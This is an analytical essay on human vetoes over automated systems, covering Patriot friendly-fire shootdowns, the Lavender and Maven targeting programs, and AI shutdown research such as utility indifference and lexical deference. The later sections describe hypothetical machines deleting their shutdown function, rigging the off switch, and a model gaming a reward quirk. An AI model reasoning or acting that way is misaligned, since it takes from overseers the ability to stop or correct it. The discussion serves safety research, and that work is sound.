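### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in crowded airspace where mistaken identity is more likely, and the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrived too fast for step-by-step human control. Hawley thinks the apparent success made the Army trust the mode too much. He warned about this in an unpublished 1992 paper.

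During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the rules allowed a battery to fire at such missiles in self-defence. According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

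The crew could have refused, but they had little basis for doing so. The Register (2004) reported that a British minister blamed a "system error" linked to the failure of the plane's identification equipment. He also said the troops were inexperienced, relied heavily on technology, and lacked equipment that could have helped them recognize the plane.

Commanders then wanted people to have another chance to veto any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On April 2, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready. The officer intended only to prepare, and either didn't know or didn't remember that, with the batteries in automatic mode, this order was the last approval needed to fire. A missile hit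 an American F-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, conducted the official review. It judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because crews had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, the system for identifying friendly planes performed very poorly, and batteries received little information from other radars. The Board also found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

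With so many friendly flights, even a very low error rate is dangerous. If the system mistook one flight in 20,000 for a missile, it would produce about two false alarms in 41,000 flights. A crew that approved all 11 engagements would fire on two friendly planes, while a crew that refused them all would let nine missiles through. The veto could help only if the crew could tell the two false alarms from the nine real missiles.

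The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Hawley agrees that crews need to accept that the system can be wrong, but doubts that control means much without expertise. After 1991, the Army had cut its crews' training and experience level. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly for ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had atrophied. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. The rules required "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined it, and he writes that it could mean little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

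After the second shootdown, the Air Force let Patriot units fire only with its specific authorization. The rule restored approval of each engagement, but approval often took too long to stop ballistic missiles, so the rule effectively removed Patriot from the war. Patriot units did not fire again and, luckily, there were no more missiles to stop.

*Machine Failing* (2024) looks for the causes of such accidents earlier, in how armed forces buy and develop software. Another of its cases is the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain with an oil tanker. The Navy initially blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. An organization that records a software fault as a human error gives its programmers no reason to fix it.

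### Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published an account of Lavender, a program that the Israeli military used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. Its sources were unnamed intelligence officers, and it shared their accounts with the Guardian, as Fortune (2024) reported. According to the central passage, reproduced in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), officers had sweeping permission early in the war to adopt the program's lists, with no requirement to check thoroughly why it had chosen someone or to examine the underlying intelligence. One source said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male. They did this despite knowing that the program was wrong in about 10% of cases.

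According to +972, the army gave permission to drop individual checks of Lavender's choices because staff had checked a random sample of several hundred and found about 90% of them correct. Individual checks might have shown which targets were wrong, whereas a sample like this can show only how many.

The reported check also could do almost nothing to correct the program's mistakes. It might catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but a man marked by mistake would pass as easily as a real militant. If 10% of the men on the list were wrongly marked, 10% of the men approved would be too. Lavender marked 37,000 people at one stage, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), so a 10% error rate across the whole list would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked.

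Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, quotes an officer who reviewed dozens of targets a day at 20 seconds each and felt he had "zero added-value as a human". At that speed, 60 reviews take 20 minutes. On this account, the army didn't ask for longer reviews, and a lack of time can't fully explain the haste unless the officer had a great deal of other work.

The Israeli military disputed the description. In a statement that the Guardian published, it said that the program was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, that it did not contain a list of people approved for attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the military's position is that the computer's output is only advisory and people make the key decisions. Nover reports in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender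 exists.

Both sides could be describing the same practice. A written rule may require an independent examination, and officers may still finish it in 20 seconds. Records of how long they took and how often they refused would help settle the question, but the reports and the military's reply don't include any.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The Maven Smart System is the main American targeting software. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that it combines data from many sources on one map and uses AI to label possible targets, which analysts then review. It also recommends ways to strike a chosen target. Palantir builds the platform, which has used Anthropic's Claude as its language model. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000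 targets, about one every 86 seconds.

In earlier exercises, a cell of about 20 people using Maven performed as well as one of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people working in three shifts had to review 1,000 targets in a day, each target would get less than ten minutes of one person's time. Targets in Iran may have received more, because the military had selected and reviewed many of them long before the war.

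On the first day, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Airwars later identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*). The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times.

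People familiar with the strike on an Iranian school told the Washington Post that the building was on a US target list and that the military may have mistaken it for a military site (*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A preliminary military inquiry found the United States at fault. Officials told the New York Times that the mistake was probably an ordinary human error and unlikely to have come from new technology (*U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, Oman Observer).

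A Los Angeles Times investigation, recounted in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, found that an analyst had noticed the change and flagged it in 2019, but in a software tool that had no link to the official target database. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. The military has an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone used it here.

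More time might therefore not have saved the school. The reviewers had a veto, but the information they needed to justify using it was in another system. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County caught their program's mistakes partly because they could look up the correct records. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that experts thought the military would have removed the building from the list if anyone had identified it as a school. His sources blamed the people who compiled the list, and he suggests that AI might have caught the error by comparing satellite images or searching the internet.

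Maven's role is less clear. Bloomberg reported in the autumn that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed that a person had made the final decision. These accounts don't contradict the officials who blamed human error. If Maven used the outdated database, it could have based a new recommendation on an old human mistake, and a person then approved it. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

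A United Nations mission has since found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress say that the Pentagon's investigating officer submitted a first version of the report in April and that Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, kept it. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) said the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the November elections. The Pentagon still hadn't released its findings by November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

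### What happens to a refusal

According to CSIS's account of Maven, which draws on unpublished Palantir documents, analysts check the AI's labels. Neither that account nor the reporting on Minab covers whether the software records the labels analysts reject, whether developers retrain the AI on those rejections, or whether anyone counts a rejection against an analyst's speed.

Frank Whitworth, then head of the agency that managed part of Maven, said publicly that it could support 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets on the battlefield". Dismissals count as decisions in that figure, so rejecting a target wouldn't lower the total. Spending ten minutes checking the target would lower it, whether the target was then approved or rejected. A unit judged on decisions per hour therefore has a reason to skip the checking.

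As with doctors' overrides, the right response to a refusal depends on the reason for it.

| Why someone might refuse a target | What should change |
|---|---|
| The AI has mislabelled an object | The AI that recognizes objects |
| The building used to be military but isn't now | The target database |
| Striking a valid target would kill too many civilians | The assessment of civilian harm |
| Another target is more urgent | Only the order of priorities |

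A program that recorded all four as "rejected" could learn from the last row that a valid target was invalid. It could learn from the second row to give less weight to images of buildings, when the fault was an old database entry. Mistaken labels are probably common in some conditions. Airwars reports that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30% in desert terrain where the weather changes the landscape abruptly, although CSIS says the system has improved dramatically since the 2023 and 2024 exercises.

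### Why the results of strikes teach so little

Military targeting has an extreme form of the selective labels problem. If an officer refuses to strike a building, the military may never find out who was inside. If the strike goes ahead, a drone can confirm that the missile hit the building, but a hit doesn't show that the building was a proper target. Evidence about who was inside is often in enemy territory, and the organization that collects it may have to admit to killing civilians.

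The Patriot shootdowns were about the easiest mistakes to notice, because the victims were American and British and their governments investigated. By contrast, when an American strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old Iraqi student, in February 2024, his family received a letter of condolence that was dated almost a year later and didn't explain the circumstances. An American official had said publicly that AI helped identify the targets of that night's strikes. When Airwars asked about his death, a military spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had played any part, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the official had described. If the military can't connect a death to a recommendation, it can't use the death to correct the software. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and says they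 haven't examined the technology used to choose targets.

The military had evidence almost immediately that the school in Minab had been hit, a US official told the Associated Press. Four months later, the administration still hadn't directly accepted blame, according to the AP's story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Pentagon also has fewer people to learn from such cases. Its centre for protecting civilians shrank from 40 staff to nine during 2025, and officials told The Intercept (2026) that those who remain may not investigate major incidents such as Minab.

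These gaps can make human review look useless. Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong, and reviewers refuse 10 of the wrong ones and 20 of the right ones. The other 40 wrong strikes go ahead, and the military acknowledges four of them as mistakes. The official record shows 970 strikes with an error rate of 0.4%, when the true rate is 4.1%, and 30 refusals, none of them proven right. A commander who trusted these figures might conclude that reviewers block far more good strikes than the software makes mistakes, and give reviewers even less time.

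### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, sets its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The January 2023 version requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot.

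The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected, and autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human action. An autonomous weapon may still have a supervisor who can stop it. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before use. The directive exempts supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and don't target people, which fits Patriot's automatic mode fairly well. It requires realistic testing, adequate training, and controls that trained operators can readily understand and use to switch functions on and off.

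These requirements address several of the faults behind the 2003 shootdowns. But the directive governs weapons, and Maven gives recommendations to people who decide what to strike. The directive's special approval process therefore doesn't cover much of what Maven does, and the directive doesn't set a minimum time for examining a recommendation. American doctrine still makes commanders responsible for distinguishing military from civilian targets, wherever the recommendation came from.

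### Is a veto meaningful control?

In international debates, people who want limits on autonomous weapons often call for "meaningful human control". Governments haven't agreed on what this means, and one dispute is whether a person's power to refuse is enough.

The case for relying on a veto is partly legal, because the laws of war place duties on people and a veto gives someone a definite moment to carry them out. A veto also lets people use information that the software lacks. At Minab, for example, the 2019 analyst recognized a change that the target database never recorded. A person can also reject a wrong recommendation that the software scores with high confidence, though this helps only if the refusal takes effect.

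However, the person may be there mainly to take the blame. The officer in the F-18 case faced a reprimand for failing to stop a missile within seconds, under a procedure he had apparently misunderstood. Hawley, like Bainbridge, thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. An Army general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Automation bias makes people even less likely to refuse a recommendation. In a massed missile attack, requiring human approval could lead to the deaths of the people the system protects.

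People also make terrible targeting mistakes when they have full control. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with American strikes that killed at least 42 people at an Afghan medical facility in 2015 and ten Afghan civilians in 2021. Removing the software wouldn't have corrected the Minab database. One proposal reported by the Los Angeles Times would automatically check targets against public services such as Google Maps and refer anything odd to a person. This check could give reviewers a reason to stop a strike without giving the software any authority to launch one.

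Armed forces can measure whether a particular veto amounts to control. They can include wrong targets in exercises, give reviewers the time and information they would have in a war, and count how many of those targets the reviewers reject. Patriot's record suggests that the results would be troubling. Hawley wrote in 2017 that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script and crews met situations they hadn't trained for.

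## Keeping a veto binding while learning from it

An officer who rejects a target needs the rejection to take effect even if the software assigns its recommendation 99% confidence. Under the command model of the veto, the rejection settles the case regardless of what information it provides, and the designers decide separately what the software should learn from it.

The simplest way to make a veto binding is to enforce it outside the program that makes the recommendations. For example, a hospital's ordering system can hold every drug order until a doctor approves it. The order will still wait, whatever the program learns from past vetoes. This works as long as the program can't change or bypass the ordering system.

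A more capable machine might do either. Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains why adding a shutdown function to the machine's code isn't enough. If the machine can rewrite its code and predicts that a shutdown would leave its goal unfinished, it has a reason to delete the function. Researchers have therefore looked for goals that give a machine no reason to interfere with a veto.

### Indifference to the switch

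Stuart Armstrong made the first proposal, *utility indifference*. The machine has one utility function for normal operation, U_N, and another for shutting down safely, U_S. If somebody presses the switch, the machine's utility is U_S plus a compensation θ, where

θ = max E[U_N] − max E[U_S].

Suppose the machine's expected score is 100 points if it carries on and 10 if it shuts down. Without compensation, a shutdown would lose it 90 points, so it has an incentive to prevent one. Adding 90 points to the shutdown score makes the two outcomes equal, so the machine gains nothing by influencing the switch. If shutting down were worth more than carrying on, the machine would have an incentive to press the switch itself.

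But the machine also gains nothing by keeping the switch working. Suppose deleting the shutdown function frees memory worth 1 point to the task. If somebody then presses the switch, the machine keeps running and does damage worth −50 under U_S.

| | Function kept | Function deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Utility if nobody presses the switch | 100 | 101 |
| Value of U_S if somebody presses it | 10 | −50 |
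| Compensation | 90 | 151 |
| Utility if somebody presses it | 100 | 101 |

The compensation grows to cover the damage, so the machine does best by deleting the function. Arbital credits this objection to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein. Fixing the compensation at 90 would make deletion unattractive, but the amount would be wrong as soon as circumstances changed. If the task became worth 120, the machine would lose 20 points by being shut down and would again have a reason to resist.

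Another version has the machine act as if the switch always had a fixed chance of being pressed, such as 25%, so that it has no reason to try to change that chance. Such a machine could buy a lottery ticket and arrange for the switch to be pressed if the ticket loses. It would then calculate that the ticket had a 75% chance of winning. The learning algorithms that ignore overrides avoid these problems only because they can't represent an interruption. According to Arbital, a more general intelligence probably wouldn't have that limitation.

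### Ranking deference above the task

Aran Nayebi gives the machine a positive reason to accept a veto. His machine has five separate objectives, in this order:

1. Wait for the person's approval.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid actions that close off future options.
5. Do the task.

The order is *lexical*, like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. The machine adds up its weighted scores on all five objectives, but the weights are so far apart that no success on a lower objective can make up for a failure on a higher one.

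Suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10 points, and the smallest penalty for closing off options is 0.5. Weights of 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1 then meet Nayebi's conditions. Waiting scores +1 on the first objective and acting without approval scores −1, so acting loses 2 × 73 = 146 points. It could gain at most 84 points for truthfulness, 41 for caution and 20 for the task, or 145 in total, so it always scores at least 1 point less than waiting.

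This holds no matter how sure the machine is of what the person would say, because the points for waiting don't depend on what it has learned. The ranking therefore avoids the problem of fully updated deference. It also avoids Garber and colleagues' odd result that giving the person more information could make a machine less willing to wait.

The proof covers a one-round game and requires a known limit on the task's value. If the task in this example could be worth 100 points, acting without approval might gain as much as 325, and the ranking would fail.

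Nayebi also proved a result for games with many rounds, including games in which the machine creates copies of itself that inherit its objectives. Even if the machine has learned its objectives imperfectly and plans imperfectly, the probability that it acts without approval, lies or closes off options stays below a limit proportional to those errors.

However, the conditions of this second proof are very restrictive. They require the safety margin for each objective to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a total that includes the first four weights, where γ is the discount factor. The margin for the fourth objective is smaller than the fourth weight, and the total is more than four times that weight, so γ must be below 1/9. This means a reward one round away counts for less than a ninth as much as the same reward now. The guarantee therefore doesn't come close to covering an agent that plans over hundreds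 of steps.

Accepting vetoes also doesn't ensure good results. Nayebi proved that a machine can defer perfectly and still do harm on average, or do good on average without deferring. For the one-round game, he shows that people benefit if shutting down is harmless on average and the person is *vigilant*, meaning they stop every action that looks worse than a shutdown on the available evidence. The testers in Anthropic's experiment, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, were far from vigilant.

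Requiring a machine to wait for approval before every action could make this worse, because a person who sees hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them. Designers who want the person to stay vigilant also have to decide which actions should require approval.

### Deciding when to ask

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) model the choice between acting and asking a person. They leave a trained agent unchanged and add a layer that makes this choice for each action the agent proposes. At the same time, the person chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it.

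| | The person trusts | The person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| The machine acts | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| The machine asks | The action goes ahead | The person can replace or stop it |

The person has a veto only in the bottom right corner. This veto isn't binding, because the person can't stop the machine if it chooses to act. Overman and Bayati deliberately ruled out forced overrides to study what would lead a machine to submit to oversight voluntarily.

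Their main theorem is that if the machine benefits from acting where it used to ask, the change can't make the person worse off. This requires a shared measure of value that rises and falls with each player's own value whenever that player alone changes strategy, and it requires that the person gets no separate benefit from being asked. The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the two players the same reward, but then the theorem is true by definition.

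If the person's and the machine's rewards can each differ from a common reward by up to κ at every step, the person can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that is 40 points, nearly as much as the 50-point penalty for a safety violation in one of the paper's experiments.

In that experiment, an agent had learned an efficient route across a grid before the researchers put lava in its way. Asking and overseeing each carried a penalty of 0.1 points, so overseeing a single step was worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a violation by more than 0.4 percentage points. The simulated person could only pick a random move that avoided the lava. Violations still fell from about 15% to zero during training, while both players stepped in less often, down from about half the time to 28%.

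Overman and Bayati then trained two language models on 114 office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, and tested them on 30 others. One model played the agent and the other played the human. At risky steps, the agent asked 99.4% of the time and the simulated human oversaw 99.8% of the time. At safe steps, the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%.

These figures are impressive for coordination between two models. But the researchers had specified which steps were risky and how much harm they could do, and oversight at those steps always prevented the harm. In practice, overseers get tired and miss things, and a penalty for asking may teach a machine to act alone where nobody has specified the danger.

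### A request that the person can read as news

The overseer in that game knows as much as the machine. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026), only the person knows what she values, and only the machine knows how good its proposal is.

In the main example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors have detected that a bracket is giving way, which the operator can't see from the floor. With a broken bracket, there is a 70% chance that the stack topples (−1,000 points to her) and a 20% chance that the item falls (−700), so the grasp is worth −840 on average. With a sound bracket it is worth +430. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so to her the grasp is worth

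0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49.

She estimates the grasp at +49, so she would let the robot go ahead. If the robot asks her to review the grasp, the interruption takes 100 points off the result. If she treats the request as routine, her estimate doesn't change and she approves, so the result is −940 instead of −840. A robot that predicts this does better by not asking, and the stack probably falls.

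Now suppose they both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The request raises her probability of a hazard from 30% to 100%, she stops the grasp, and the loss is only the 100 points for asking. The wording of the request is the same in both cases, but it helps in the second because she can infer from it that there is a hazard.

The robot doesn't know her values either, and some operators might be happy with the grasp despite the hazard. Tong shows that when requests are credible, asking about a hazard is worthwhile if the chance that she would object exceeds 100/840, or about 12%, regardless of how likely she thought a hazard was beforehand. When she ignores the meaning of a request, she must also have already thought a hazard more than 34% likely, since only then would she stop the grasp. In some cases that meet only the first condition, the robot knows of a danger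 and the operator would want to stop the grasp, but she doesn't use her veto.

A request can be informative without being perfectly reliable. This operator will stop the grasp once her probability of a hazard passes 34%, and she starts at 30%. If the robot always asks about hazards, it could also ask about 80% of safe grasps and she would still be right to stop every grasp it asks about. But if only 1% of grasps are hazardous, the robot can ask about no more than 2% of the safe ones. In 1,000 grasps, that allows 19 false requests alongside the 10 genuine ones. With one more, a request would no longer justify stopping. As a machine improves and hazards become rarer, its requests must also become rarer if they are still to justify stopping.

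Designers can make a machine's questions meaningless without noticing. Cursor's Composer learned to ask clarifying questions because of a quirk in its reward, so a user would have been right to read little into them.

Over several rounds, the operator can learn from results. In this example one hazardous grasp is enough, because any outcome would raise her estimate above 34%, but that outcome may be the stack falling. The robot could also ask in the first round, even though she will approve anyway, so that she takes its next request seriously. Tong proved that this can be better than never asking, but didn't compare it with learning from accidents or work out the best mix of the two.

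The robot in the model can only act or ask; it can't cancel the grasp or tell the operator about the bracket. A real robot should at least tell her. A message such as "bracket failing on the top shelf" gives her a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on how often the robot has interrupted her before.

### Measures against erosion

Reason codes, short menus from which people pick why they refused, help a program avoid learning the wrong lesson from a veto. At the Saudi hospital, such reasons suggested that many overrides weren't really rejections. But the reasons may be inaccurate, and choosing them takes time. At ten seconds each, giving reasons for the 138,720 dismissals of the Mayo Clinic's alert about suicidal thoughts would have taken nurses 385 hours in six months. Asking only about refusals also makes it easier to approve than to refuse. A hospital could let every veto take effect at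 once and then ask for a reason in a random tenth of all cases, including approvals.

Random review helps fill the gaps in the record of vetoes. The careful reviewer in the earlier examples approves 875 of 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them bad. A second expert who checks 100 of her approvals at random has a 90% chance of finding at least one mistake. Checking 300 should reveal about seven and, at ten minutes each, takes 50 hours. The case for random review is based more on statistics than on trials. A random sample includes the program's mistakes in proportion to how common they are, even where the program is confident. Random review should supplement the review of individual cases. The Israeli army reportedly allowed it to replace that review with Lavender.

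Planted errors are a remedy for fading attention, and the best-known example is in airport security. In *threat image projection*, software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners who flag the bag are told that it was a test, and those who clear it are told that they missed something. The tests let managers measure performance, which they could never do with real weapons because those are too rare.

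They may also improve performance. In laboratory searches that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007, short bursts of common targets with feedback helped people miss fewer targets when targets became rare again.

With this improvement, a reviewer who had become stricter about what justifies a veto will also go back to blocking more good recommendations. In the earlier example with 10 bad recommendations in 1,000, the improvement is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least 18 times as much harm as a needless veto. Scoring individual reviewers also takes many tests, because one who catches 16 of 20 planted errors could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 58% to 92%. The program must also leave the planted cases out of its training data.

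Noti and Chen found that withholding advice in some cases helps people keep their own judgement, although these people may more readily adopt the advice they do see. In the same experiment, people who always saw advice came to imitate the algorithm even though they had to record their own estimate first, so delaying advice isn't enough by itself.

Delay still has some benefit. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people relied less on wrong advice when they had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance the most.

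Withholding advice does the most harm when the advice is good. If it would lower a doctor's error rate from 20% to 10%, withholding it in 50 of 1,000 cases leads to about five extra errors. In return, the hospital gets 50 judgements that the program hasn't influenced, which it can use to check the doctor's skills and train the program. Hospitals should withhold advice only in cases where an error can still be corrected.

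Finally, organizations can keep veto rates out of performance targets. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting a machine's output quickly instead of examining it. The alleged 1% target at naviHealth is an extreme case. Without such targets, managers lose a statistic that is easy to collect but a poor measure of judgment. Two reviewers who each veto 8% of recommendations look identical, even if one stops only bad recommendations and the other only good ones. Managers can tell them apart with planted errors and random reviews, though these take more work.

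### What current rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Gaube and colleagues describe its purpose as reducing the risks that technical safeguards can't eliminate. Companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. Overseers must therefore have a real veto, but the article doesn't set a minimum share of errors they have to catch, so a hospital could meet the letter of these requirements with a reviewer who approves nearly everything.

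Article 15 of the Act requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs affect the systems' later inputs. This kind of feedback makes a record of vetoes misleading.

The Act counts emergency patient triage as high-risk. It doesn't list content moderation, and it excludes military systems. The rules for most high-risk uses, including triage, were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers negotiated a postponement to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

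Microsoft's approach is to describe how the model itself should behave. On September 14, 2026, it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its in-house MAI models (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). The 37-page draft should guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, calls it a constitution of sorts for future models (Reuters, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*).

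THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The ranking is close to Nayebi's, but is expressed in words instead of weights. Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training, so there is no evidence of how well a model would follow it. Even a model that nearly always followed it would need an outside control for the remaining cases.

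### Binding the machine to mistaken vetoes

The obvious objection to a binding veto is that people are often wrong. When only 10 in 1,000 recommendations are bad, the careful reviewer stops 8 of them and about 50 good ones. If the machine could override vetoes it calculated were almost certainly mistaken, many of those 50 good recommendations might go ahead. Milli and colleagues' proof that a robot can do better by disobeying some orders supports this.

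But that proof assumes a correct model of what people want, and a veto matters most when the model is wrong. If the machine could override a veto whenever it was confident, people would lose their protection against the errors it can't detect.

Designers can reduce mistaken vetoes without giving the machine the final decision. One way is to decide in advance who has a veto. For example, the makers of a self-driving car can put the off switch out of a toddler's reach, so that the car doesn't have to judge whether to obey the toddler.

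Another option is to send each vetoed recommendation to a second reviewer. The first veto takes effect at once, and only the second reviewer can lift it. If she is as careful as the first reviewer and their mistakes are unrelated, she would release about 47 good recommendations and one or two bad ones out of the 58 vetoed. Without the second review, the vetoes do more good than harm only if a bad recommendation does over six times as much damage as a needless veto. With it, 0.4 times as much damage is enough, not counting the time for 58 extra reviews.

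Appeals have weaknesses too. When Gaube and colleagues applied their oversight framework to hiring, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. The second reviewer should therefore judge the case without seeing the first decision. Appeals also take time, which a crew facing a missile attack doesn't have. A mistaken veto in that situation can kill people, and commanders have to decide beforehand whether a binding veto or automatic fire is the smaller risk.

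Where a case can wait, the harm from a mistaken veto also depends on whether the hospital checks the veto before the program learns from it. If the program learns from it immediately, one reviewer's error can change the advice for every similar patient. Checking it first against the reviewer's reasons, a second opinion or the patient's outcome limits the error to that one patient.
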